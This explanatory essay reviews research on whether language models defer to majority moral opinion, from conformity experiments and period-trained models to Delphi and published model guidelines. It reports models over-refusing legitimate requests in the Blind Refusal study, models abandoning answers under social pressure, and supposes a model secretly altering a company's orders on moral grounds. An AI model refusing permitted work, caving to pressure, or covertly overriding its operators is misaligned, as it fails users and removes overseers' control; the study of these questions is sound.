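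This experiment mainly tested how much conformity remains when the prompt names no speaker, and most of it did. The conformity rate was 66.5% when the prompt stated the wrong answer without a speaker, 57.4% when it attributed the answer to numbered people, and 79.4% when it attributed the answer to a panel of expert professors. Expert status therefore had some effect, but the panel added only 13 points to the effect of the bare statement. Comparing the panel only with a request to double-check would lead to attributing the whole 69-point difference to social influence.

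Wang and Koch ran a similar control on moral dilemmas. They told four models that "an earlier response" had taken a certain position, without saying whose response it was. The models adopted the position in 5.0 to 23.3% of cases, compared with 7.5 to 12.9% when they were told the response came from another AI. This suggests that mentioning another AI adds little to the effect of stating the position. That effect was much smaller than the one Hu and Qu found, perhaps because Wang and Koch's models were larger and their prompt stated the position only once.

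### How many others does it take?

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, responded to groups of different sizes when filling a blank in a sentence. The researchers first recorded the words each model chose alone, then told it that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen a different one. They repeated each question 100 times under each condition, which let them measure small changes in how often the model chose a word.

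When the group preferred a word that the model already used sometimes, the model chose it 22 percentage points more often with one other participant and 49 points more often with ten. Nearly all of the increase came by the fifth participant. With ten participants, the model shifted 30 points toward a word it otherwise never used if that word meant nearly the same as its favorite, but it did not shift toward a word with a very different meaning.

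This resembles the distance effect in moral dilemmas, although a word with a very different meaning may just be a bad answer. Switching between two suitable words also doesn't make the answer worse, so a model has little reason to resist. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps. If that worked for moral views, it could move a model away from a consensus that it wouldn't abandon in one step, whether or not the arguments were good. Neither this study nor *Beyond Sycophancy* tested this.

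### Majorities without arguments on moral questions

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favored one of two answers, without explaining why. On factual questions, the models followed these claims more often toward the right answer (40.2%) than away from it (31.8%). On moral questions from the ETHICS test set, the rates were 36.8% toward the right answer and 37.1% away from it. They conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

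That conclusion goes too far, because the models matched the ETHICS answers only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, no better than guessing between two options. Sorting their answers into "right" and "wrong" was therefore effectively random, and the two groups would respond to pressure about equally whatever the models knew. Something may have gone wrong when the researchers converted the questions to a two-option format, since leading models agreed with people's majority verdicts on nearly nine in ten ETHICS items in the study by Machidon and colleagues.

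The experiment does show that many models changed moral answers without being given an argument. Models abandoned a supposedly right answer at rates ranging from 10.4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 68.2% for GPT-4o mini. Claims about experts moved them more than claims about the majority. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average rate from 37.1% to 50.7%, while telling them to judge independently of any consensus lowered it to 16.3%. Kim and Flanigan did not test a version that stated the answer without a source, so some of these changes may have come from the statement alone.

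The effect is much smaller when other people's opinion is one detail in a longer story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. Adding a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" to the posts changed 11.6% of verdicts, and adding one reporting that everyone approved changed 9.1%.

These percentages include changes unrelated to persuasion, since adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather, changed 8.1% of verdicts. Subtracting that leaves roughly 3.5 points for others' disapproval and only 1 for their approval. The direction of the changes is better evidence that disapproval had some effect, because it made models blame the narrator 4.3 points more often, the largest shift of any cue. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, far more than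 either approval or disapproval.

Social pressure can also move a model in the opposite direction from the one urged. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that had to save either five young people or six old ones. Without any pressure it saved the old, but when the prompt urged it to save the old, it saved the young in six of eight trials. A study that applies pressure in only one direction would miss this.

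People, too, respond to majority opinion presented without arguments. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,159 people judged dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Participants who saw short summaries of how divided or certain other people were, with no arguments, weakened or strengthened their judgments more often than a control group did.

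### Can it be rational to defer to numbers?

Wang and Koch write that headcount isn't a form of evidence, but it can be. If several people have thought about a question separately, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, their agreement is a reason to doubt a contrary view. Suppose a question has two possible answers, n people disagree with the model, and each has the same probability p of being right. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

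odds that the model is right = odds before × ((1 − p)/p)ⁿ

A model that is 80% confident in a judgment puts the odds that it is right at 4 to 1. If three people disagree and each is right 60% of the time, the odds fall to 4 × (0.4/0.6)³ ≈ 1.2, or about 54%. If ten people disagree, the model's confidence should fall to about 6%. On these assumptions, a model would be mistaken to ignore ten people who disagree.

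The calculation assumes that the ten people formed their opinions independently. If nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, they all count as one person, and confidence should fall only to 73%. Moral opinions are rarely independent, since people take them from parents, religions, newspapers and one another. The participants in *Beyond Sycophancy* were even less independent because they were copies of one model with assigned positions, though that information was not available to the model they were trying to persuade.

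It also matters whether people are more often right than wrong on the question. If p, the chance that a person is right, is below 0.5, the same formula makes other people's disagreement a reason for more confidence. Nobody can measure p for a disputed moral question without already knowing the answer, but one warning sign is a majority that profits from a practice whose victims have no say, as in slavery and animal farming. Some philosophers deny that moral questions have correct answers. If they are right, p has no meaning, and counting opinions shows only what people approve of.

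Models also have reason to be cautious about majority opinion because their training data usually includes the majority view many times. If a model's judgment already reflects that view, being told that most people hold it adds no information, and shifting toward it again counts the same evidence twice. A poll would add information only if it covered people who write little online or showed that opinion had changed since training.

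Deference is easier to defend when other people's views help determine the right answer. Whether it is rude to arrive late to a dinner depends on what the hosts and guests expect, so a report that nearly all of them would mind is directly relevant. Deference is also easier to defend when other people may know facts that the model doesn't. For example, friends who say that a narrator overreacted may have seen the argument. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* accepts that changing a verdict for this reason can be sensible. Neither defense applies to a question such as whether animal suffering matters, because the majority has no special access to the facts and its approval doesn't settle the question.

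Researchers could test whether models treat the number of people who hold a view as evidence by varying how those people reached it. If a model does, its judgment should change more when ten people reached the view separately than when they all copied it from one article. The closest existing evidence, from factual questions, shows the opposite pattern. In two of the small models that Hu and Qu tested, six named speakers who each gave the same wrong answer overturned 62.7% of correct answers, while one unattributed line repeated six times overturned 74.7%.

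## Do models trained only on older texts share the moral views of their time?

Models trained only on old texts reproduce moral views that most people have since abandoned, though researchers have checked this on only a handful of questions. These period models test deference to the majority more directly than current models do, because people have already made up their minds about many majority views of 1850 or 1913, while nobody can be sure which of today's are wrong. If an argument led a period model to a view that its era rejected, that would be good evidence that models can respond to reasons against the majority view in their training texts. Nobody has shown a period model doing this, but the existing ones reason so poorly that the lack of an example proves little.

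### Why a modern model can't play the part

Prompting a current model to answer like someone from 1914 would be much cheaper than training one on older texts, but its answers may still sound modern. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o continued passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, and another model dated the results by their style. Most of the continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose, whether the prompt contained one example or twenty. Fine-tuning a smaller model on period passages corrected the apparent date but didn't fully convince experts. Asked to pick the authentic text out of four answers, the experts chose the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30%.

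Newer models imitate old prose far better. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on *Chronologic*, a benchmark of 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. They found that GPT-6-Astra's answers usually matched the style of the requested date to within about four years. But leading models still exaggerate what now seems strange about the past, for example by making female characters too pious.

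Even good imitation wouldn't solve the main problem, because a modern model's condemnation of slavery in the voice of 1850 would still only match present-day opinion.

### Building a model that stops in 1930

The alternative is to pretrain a model from scratch on texts published before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest such models, talkie-1930. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The texts stop at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

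All of this text was originally on paper, and the software that transcribes it makes many mistakes. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

Later writing also gets in through wrong catalog dates and new introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie can still produce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a stricter audit for a set of small Polish models trained on texts from 1800 to 1918. Kocur removed all 331 documents containing the word "hitler" but could not use "stalin" to detect later text because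 it was a surname in the press of 1914. After the audit, known or suspected later text made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. When a prompt mentioned the fall of the Berlin Wall, the largest model dated it to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

Post-training is harder, since there were no chatbot conversations in 1930 to train on. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had one version of Claude grade its replies and another chat with it to produce more training examples. They acknowledge that Claude's feedback inevitably makes talkie's behavior more modern.

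Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to avoid this with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They built its example replies from period documents and discarded any reply that used a word missing from its source passage, apart from basic words such as "the". Claude still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, so some modern influence may remain.

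### Twelve moral questions for a model from 1930

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked talkie and GPT-5.5 twelve moral questions adapted from long-running opinion surveys. The questions covered married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, spanking, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for guns, and whether an openly homosexual person may teach.

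Each question was an unfinished sentence, which the model completed with a one-word judgment and then a reason. The researchers drew 25 answers per question and chose one to represent the model. It had to be coherent, and they preferred one on the side the model took most often. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. The paper prints three of talkie's answers:

| Subject | Verdict | Reason |
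|---|---|---|
| Death penalty for murder | "justifiable" | "murder is a crime so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished" |
| Spanking a child who misbehaves | "justifiable" | "it prevents him from doing worse" |
| Marriage between people of different races | "unsuccessful" | "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage" |

Many Americans still accept the death penalty and spanking, so only the answer on interracial marriage reflects a consensus that people have clearly abandoned. Even that answer reads more like a prediction than a moral judgment. The verdict on spanking is also less firm than it looks, because some answers were in favor and others against, as with euthanasia.

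The ten disagreements probably overstate how much talkie and a modern model differ on moral questions in general. For four of the questions, the researchers started from a list of subjects on which public opinion had moved most. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers limited it to two options.

It is harder to say whether talkie agrees with the people of 1930, because nobody polled them on these subjects. Yakura and colleagues compared eight of its verdicts with the oldest Gallup polls, which began in the mid-1930s, and five matched the majority. Coin flips would match at least five of eight 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of agreement. The three mismatches aren't evidence of disagreement either. On abortion, poll respondents were asked about a specific case and talkie about abortion in general. Opinion may also have changed between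 1930 and the poll, or the people who published may have held different views from everyone else.

The study mainly tested how 240 people in the United States and Britain would react to the two models, with each person assigned to one. Participants guessed how their model would complete four of the sentences, and scored 5 if they got both the side and the reason right. They averaged 4.27 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5. Participants had up to three tries per sentence, with feedback after each, and only their best try counted, so they could find the right side among "good", "bad" and "neither" by elimination. The scores therefore don't show that people know what their great-grandparents thought.

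Conversations with talkie did change how participants saw the past. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good fell from 5.49 to 4.66. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

### Prejudice from old newspapers and novels

Other period models give clearer examples of views that most people now reject, but fewer moral verdicts. Kocur gave two of the Polish models the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a stock heading in newspapers of the time. The smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The larger one imitated a population study, and its made-up figures included 82,000 Jews in the province in total but 700,000 foreign Jews.

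The heading makes such text likely, so these continuations show that a model can reproduce the prejudice, but not how often it does. Kocur therefore also ran 2,577 neutral prompts through the larger model. About 12% of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. This suggests a rate of roughly 1% across all continuations, with a wide margin of error because the sample is so small. A model that continues a newspaper column is not giving its own opinion, and nobody could ask these models for one because they can't follow instructions.

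Göttlich, Loibner and Voth built Ranke-4B, a family of period models with several cutoff dates. In *History LLMs*, they claim that such models reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgments more reliably than modern models do, but they give no figures. They also repeat a warning that the surviving and digitized archives are a skewed sample of what people wrote.

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, fine-tuned three modern models on 593 bestselling novels, making a separate copy of each model for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They had every copy finish sentences, such as one about the CEO at a job interview. With Llama 3 70B, the CEO was a woman in 8% of completions from the 1950s copy and 22% from the 2010s copy. When the sentence was about a woman's engagement, her partner was another woman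 in 2% of completions from the 1950s copy and 12% from the 2010s copy.

These trends resemble real changes in attitudes, but other results don't. The share of completions that made a mathematician Black fell from 28% to 6%. Madhusudan and colleagues link the fall to the scarcity of Black scientists in recent fiction. That doesn't explain the high starting point, since 1950s bestsellers are unlikely to have featured many Black mathematicians. The 28% more likely comes from the underlying modern model. The researchers also found no mention of CEOs in the 1950s novels, so the 1950s copy's associations with CEOs must come at least partly from later texts. Each percentage is based on only 50 completions, so the rise in female CEOs is a change from four to eleven. The study also measures stereotypes rather than moral judgments, and a model could associate men with running companies without judging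 that women shouldn't run them.

### Which time is "their time"?

A period model's training texts stop at a cutoff date, but some are older. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking talkie 100 times what year it was. The median answer was about 1860. In one reply, James Buchanan was president and Abraham Lincoln was expected to succeed him. Breen partly attributes these answers to the etiquette manuals used in post-training, one of which dates from 1859. When asked about itself, talkie mostly described a well-off, literate man, often in London.

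Training on texts from many decades makes dissent difficult to recognize. In 1860 slavery was still legal in much of the United States, and by 1930 few people defended it. If talkie condemned slavery, it might be departing from a common view of 1860 or repeating the usual view of 1930. The problem is greater for TypewriterLM, because its texts cover more than two centuries.

Views that later prevailed can also be common in print long before they become law. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) puts parliamentary support for women's suffrage at 74%, with 19% opposed, though legislation took decades to pass. TypewriterLM's training texts include parliamentary debates. If the model endorsed votes for women, it would look ahead of its time but might only be reflecting the speeches in those texts.

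### Too weak to dissent?

To follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion, a model must be able to follow arguments in general. *Chronologic* tests this ability indirectly, with questions that require models to fill gaps in period passages, write for a given historical setting, and recall facts or draw conclusions using the knowledge of the time. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing | Knowledge and inference |
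|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie writes for a historical setting better than GPT-4o, but it is far worse at tasks that depend on knowledge and logic. It does much better when researchers measure the probability it assigns to an authentic answer instead of having it write one. On that measure, its base version beat every other open model in the comparison. So talkie seems to have learned what people of the period would say without being able to infer much from it.

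TypewriterLM looks weaker still. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, its base version got 27.9% right, while guessing would get about 25%. Talkie got 35.6%, and a small modern Qwen model got 51.6%. Part of the gap with Qwen comes from questions about things nobody knew in 1913. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same design and amount of computing, and found that removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the difference between talkie's score and its twin's.

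The moral questions exposed similar limits. When Yakura and colleagues added "because" to the end of a verdict, talkie tended to repeat the verdict as its own reason. Telling it to avoid circular reasoning didn't help, and words from the instruction turned up in its answers. The researchers eventually put the verdict into a second prompt that asked for a reason, so the reasons in the paper came after the verdicts and can't have produced them.

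It is hard to tell why a period model keeps the views of its time. It might be deferring to its training texts, or it might not have understood an objection to those views. Apparent dissent is also hard to explain, since it could come from a minority of the old texts, from later documents that got past the filter, or from Claude's influence during post-training.

### An argument from premises the era accepted

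A better experiment would give a capable period model a sound argument against a common view of its time. The premises would have to be true and already accepted by people then, so they must be ones that both periods share.

An argument about women in high political office could start from the premise that it is unfair to bar people from an office because of a trait that doesn't stop them from filling it well. The second premise would be that Elizabeth I was a woman and governed England well, so being a woman doesn't stop a person from governing well. Barring women from high office because they are women is therefore unfair. The researcher would first ask the model about each premise separately and continue only if it agreed with both.

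The model should also read a broken version, in which the second premise says only that Elizabeth spoke several languages. Suppose it gives a probability of 20% to the verdict that women may hold high office, 45% after the sound argument and 40% after the broken one. The effect of the reasoning is then

(45 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 5 points

and the other 20 points come from reading any text on that side. Since period models are better at recognizing answers than at writing them, the probabilities would be more informative than a written reply.

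A control on a neutral subject would help show whether the model is deferring to its texts or reasoning poorly. The same form of argument could support hiring left-handed clerks because some have kept excellent accounts. If the model can't draw that conclusion, its failure to draw the one about women isn't evidence of deference. If it initially rated both conclusions about equally doubtful but accepts only the argument for clerks, deference becomes the more likely explanation. The researcher should also ask about the premises again afterwards.

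The hardest part is making sure that the model isn't repeating someone else's argument. John Stuart Mill cited Elizabeth as a capable ruler in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), so talkie's training texts probably include something close to this argument. Researchers could search the training texts and choose a view that almost nobody at the time disputed. For a view that some writers disputed, they could train one model with those writers' works and one without. Underwood and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models in this way to study how particular writers changed opinions about marriage.

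No published study appears to have run this experiment. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers a related subject, with 18 historical models spanning nine centuries and tasks that include predicting how moral views will change. But a model could predict the next change by extending a trend, without being swayed by any argument. Yakura and colleagues describe a game, not yet built, in which players try to change the past using only arguments that would have made sense at the time. In their actual study, participants often challenged talkie for endorsing equality in general while judging particular groups harshly. The experiment needs inconsistencies of this kind, but the paper doesn't report whether talkie ever changed a verdict in response.

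The test may soon be practical, since Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They also hope to use their own period models instead of Claude as judges during post-training, which would remove one way modern opinions can enter the models.

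## Can today's models dissent from the moral consensus of their own time, and should they?

Today's models can name and argue for moral views that most people today reject. There is little evidence that they hold such views consistently, and they often decline to act on a moral judgment even when nearly everyone would share it. People disagree about whether models should depart from the consensus more readily, since one that did could do harm by following a bad argument.

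Dissent can mean four things, and the evidence differs for each. If a language model had existed in the America of 1850, when many states banned marriage between black and white people, it could have identified the ban as worth questioning, argued against it, endorsed the view that it was wrong, or acted on that view by helping a couple evade the law. A model might do the first three without ever helping the couple.

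### Naming what people may not say

An informal experiment tested whether models can name such views by asking three Claude models and two OpenAI models for present-day taboos that might deserve moral questioning. Each model was given the same prompt ten times. The prompt used the example of Casimir Liszinski, a Polish nobleman executed in 1689 for denying that God exists. This example gave few hints about the answers because religious taboos are weak in the modern West.

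The prompt asked for taboos on discussing something, not on doing it, because training a model to be harmless might keep it from thinking clearly about subjects that people avoid. It also excluded any belief held by a large group, since Claude models readily help people express those. The experimenter scored each answer as a genuine taboo, a mistake or a repeat, partly by asking whether it would feel uncomfortable to post the forbidden opinion on Twitter. This test is only a rough guide, because few people would want to post a plain error such as 1 + 1 = 4 either, even though no taboo forbids it.

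The models often named real taboos, though GPT-4o did badly. One wrong answer was that it is taboo to call death bad in itself, which many philosophers and religions openly do. With an earlier version of the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a taboo against saying that a person can have a deeper relationship with another person than with a dog.

One person did all the scoring, and ten runs are too few to rank the models. The models may also have answered from memory, since they had probably read a list of taboo questions that the psychologist Steven Pinker published in 2006. One reader noted that the published examples would be familiar to anyone who follows online forums about the far future. A model that gave those answers could be disagreeing with the public but repeating the usual opinion of a small community that writes a lot. But the experimenter had published only the less provocative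 answers, so the rest may have been more original.

The experiment also didn't test which taboos are mistaken. A taboo can protect a good norm as well as a bad one, so a model could score perfectly by listing things that people are right not to say. Period models would allow a better test, using taboos that people have since reconsidered.

### Arguing for a view and endorsing it

Current models can easily argue for an unpopular view. In the debates described earlier, they argued for whichever side researchers assigned. The philosopher Seth Lazar points out that models can justify any side of a single problem, so a good argument is poor evidence of what a model would endorse. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he recommends checking whether a model's judgments on many questions fit together.

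Lazar describes an experiment of this kind, run with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury. They took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, each clearly more worth choosing than the last. A series might run from saving one life to saving a thousand, for instance. The models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had each model choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model with settled values should choose better versions of a statement more often. The best models scored 70 to 80% on this measure of coherence, and a base model scored 10%.

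The models were less coherent on subjects further from their post-training. Lazar suggests that the character a model acquires in post-training may not extend to unfamiliar questions, but has not yet tested this. If Lazar is right, a model's judgment would be least reliable on views that almost everyone rejects, because its training probably includes few examples of how to assess them.

There is little evidence of endorsement. Some models express less prejudice against animals than most people do, but they may have absorbed this from writers on animal ethics. A model that endorses an unpopular view after a conversation may just be easy to persuade, since many models can be talked into either side of a question. None of the experiments described so far shows a model reaching an unpopular verdict because of a good argument and then keeping it when presented with a bad argument against it.

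### Acting when a rule is unjust

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) provides the best evidence on how models act. It tests whether they help people get around rules that don't deserve obedience. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 requests for help, involving 19 kinds of authority from national governments to landlords. In most requests, the rule was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by someone without the authority to do so, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One user, for example, was a journalist facing censorship by an authoritarian government. In the control requests, the rule was fair and properly applied.

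The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply gave advice the user could act on. Two people checked 200 of these judgments and agreed with nearly all of them. An automated filter flagged 57.4% of the requests about defective rules because helping would require potentially dangerous knowledge, such as how to get past a security system. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the paper's other percentages.

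| Requests | Helped with defective rule | Helped with fair rule | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 24.6% | 4.2% | 20 |
| Dangerous knowledge needed | about 13% | about 4% | 9 |
| No dangerous knowledge needed | 40.4% | about 7% | 33 |
| All requests, Grok 4 only | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 |

Models therefore refused about three quarters of the requests to evade defective rules, and most of them even when the filter flagged no danger. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped least, in 7.7 to 10.8% of these cases, and letting them reason before answering made no difference. Pattison and colleagues describe Grok 4 as more permissive but not more discriminating, though the second claim depends on the measure. The gap between how often it helped evade defective rules and fair ones was 24.5 points, which is above average. But it was less than twice as likely to help evade a defective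 rule as a fair one, while the average model was about six times as likely.

Models were hardly more likely to help when they recognized that a rule was defective. They discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of all replies about defective rules and in 56.5% of the refusals. These figures imply that they helped in about 26% of the cases where they discussed the question and about 23% of those where they didn't. However, these averages combine very different models, and the human reviewers counted fewer replies as genuine discussions than GPT-5.4 did.

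Some of the refusals may be reasonable. A model cannot verify a user's claim that a landlord is breaking the law, and bypassing even an unjust rule can expose the user to legal or physical risks. GPT-5.4 flagged a separate harm of this kind in about 70% of the unhelpful replies, although the researchers think that figure is too high.

The study also doesn't measure dissent from moral consensus. The researchers kept only requests in which a politically moderate observer would immediately agree that the rule was wrong. A model that refuses to help the journalist is therefore upholding a censor's rule that most people would reject. Such refusals show deference to rules, or caution about breaking them, more than deference to majority opinion. A model that won't help when nearly everyone would agree with the user seems unlikely to help when most people support the rule, but the study didn't test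 that.

### Delphi and the average moral opinion

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was built to copy moral consensus. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On new examples, Delphi matched crowd-workers' judgments 92.8% of the time, but under this measure even justified dissent counts as an error.

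The public sent Delphi more than four million questions, and some of its answers were alarming, such as that committing genocide was "okay" if it created jobs. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the website added a disclaimer within days of the launch and soon required users to accept terms before asking anything.

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, the published version of the critique discussed earlier, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object that such a system turns current opinion into a norm. A machine's answer of "It's wrong" serves as guidance on how to behave, whatever its builders intended. If its answers come from averaging people's judgments, the average becomes the standard of right and wrong.

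Talat and colleagues compare this approach with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, but people could check it by weighing the ox, and they have no comparable way to check an average moral judgment. Their example of a bad average is prejudice against Roma people, a majority view in some parts of Europe. They call the approach "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone debate or contest the result.

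### The reply from Delphi's builders

Jiang and colleagues answered these objections in a later version of their paper. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which is meant to describe what most people in a country believe, not to prescribe it. They accept that people might treat Delphi as a moral authority, and they warn against using it for advice.

The comparison is weak because a survey shows disagreement and Delphi's answers leave it out. Someone who reads that 70% of people consider an act wrong also learns that the rest may not, which they couldn't learn from Delphi's answer "It's wrong." Delphi would be closer to a survey if it reported percentages.

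Jiang and colleagues' reply about inconsistency is stronger. Talat and colleagues had argued that conflicting judgments can't form the basis of a coherent moral system. Jiang and colleagues respond that reflective equilibrium also starts from conflicting judgments and revises them. Conflicting judgments are therefore no obstacle in principle, although Delphi itself doesn't revise them.

They also suggest that if moral truths exist, averaging many judgments might approach them, much as averaging guesses gives a good estimate of the number of marbles in a jar. But averaging, like deferring to the majority, helps only if people's errors are independent. When a whole society shares a mistake, adding more judgments makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the mistake.

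Jiang and colleagues recognize that crowds share prejudices, and propose combining people's judgments with principles of justice to counter them. They tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that paired 38 human rights with 213 groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property." Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, most often those about poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with 0.2%.

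This result shows that a model trained on common opinion can criticize common practice, because people's ideals are often better than their conduct. But the model can do this only where the ideal is already popular. If a society believed in equal rights but also believed slaves weren't entitled to them, a model trained on its opinions would make the same exception.

The remedies also raise the question of who chooses the principles. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes two modified versions of Delphi. One added crowd judgments on subjects such as race and gender, which reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%. The other checks Delphi's judgments against ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill". It did better on deliberately difficult cases, such as genocide for the greater good, but slightly worse at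 matching the crowd on ordinary ones. This is a small step away from copying consensus, but it relies on the moral authority of Gert and the researchers who chose his rules.

### Would moral machines slow moral progress?

In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, published a few months before Delphi appeared, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argued that machines built on moral consensus would slow moral progress. People trust a machine more when it agrees with them, so companies will build in their users' values. Users will then rely on the machine and question it less, as people do with autopilots. But moral progress has mostly come from minorities who won over the majority through argument, example and self-sacrifice, and those methods can't influence a decision people have handed over to a machine.

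Kenward and Sinclair warn that a moral machine could preserve today's norms, much as English employment law still contains rules designed for masters and servants because later laws built on them. Their main concern is the environment, where they think current norms are inadequate and change is urgent.

The argument needs some idea of progress, but a complete list of correct values would defeat its purpose, since engineers could then program those values directly. Kenward and Sinclair therefore use a minimal test. A change in values counts as progress if it changes behavior in a way that makes catastrophic suffering much less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. They allow that other changes may be progress too.

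Kenward and Sinclair also reject the obvious solution of giving machines more progressive values. An engineer who copies prevailing norms can claim a kind of democratic legitimacy, while one who picks better norms is imposing a personal outlook. People may also reject such a machine's advice, because they tend to resent those who seem morally superior and to discount the opinions of outsiders, sometimes hardening their own views in response. Kenward and Sinclair expect both reactions to machines, but they knew of no study that had tested this directly.

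Their prediction looks less certain now that chatbots are in common use. They assumed that machines could offer little more than sensible reasons, which they considered one of the least effective ways to persuade people. Current models can also tell stories, answer objections and adapt to the listener. This makes rejection less likely but legitimacy a more serious question, because a machine that people listen to can change more minds without anyone having agreed to give it that influence.

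The argument that machines preserve current norms also depends on how they answer moral questions. A machine that gives only a verdict takes the decision out of public argument, but one that explains the best minority view might introduce it to people who would never otherwise have heard it.

### The case for caution

The strongest reason for caution is that a model may be unable to tell a good argument for an unpopular view from a clever bad one. As earlier sections showed, many models change their verdicts for weak reasons or for none. Delphi's answer about genocide and jobs is a crude example of how an attractive benefit can lead a model to excuse an atrocity. A person who wants help with something harmful can keep trying arguments until one works.

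A model that reasons quite well could still be wrong in most of its dissents. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 widely held moral views are mistaken. A model identifies 80% of the mistaken views, but it also wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones:

mistaken views rejected = 0.80 × 20 = 16

correct views rejected = 0.05 × 980 = 49

A model might reject 80% of mistaken consensus views and 5% of correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 consensus views were mistaken, it would reject 16 mistaken views and 49 correct ones, so about three quarters of its dissents would be errors. If 200 were mistaken, it would reject 160 mistaken views and 40 correct ones, so 80% of its dissents would be right. Two people could therefore agree about how well a model reasons but disagree about whether it should dissent, because one of them thinks the consensus is wrong more often.

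Wide use makes a model's errors more harmful. When one person follows a bad argument, others can object before it spreads. A widely used model could make the same mistake in many conversations at once, and its users might not know that others had received the same advice.

Even if a model's dissenting view is right, acting on it without people's consent is still a problem. When a minority persuades the majority, people can argue back and change their laws themselves. A model that secretly altered a company's orders to reduce animal suffering, for example, would deny people that chance. But this objection is weaker when the victims of a practice have no say in it, as with slavery and animal farming.

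### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* addresses the model and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open, to stay uncertain between competing theories, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other.

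Anthropic allows Claude to reach new and controversial conclusions when it discusses ethics, but wants its actions to follow a very strong default toward conventional behavior and respect for values that most people share, such as opposition to murder, lying and exploitation. Claude should distrust reasoning that leads to a serious conflict with those values, however convincing each step seems. On divisive political issues, Claude should present the arguments fairly and generally not volunteer its own opinion.

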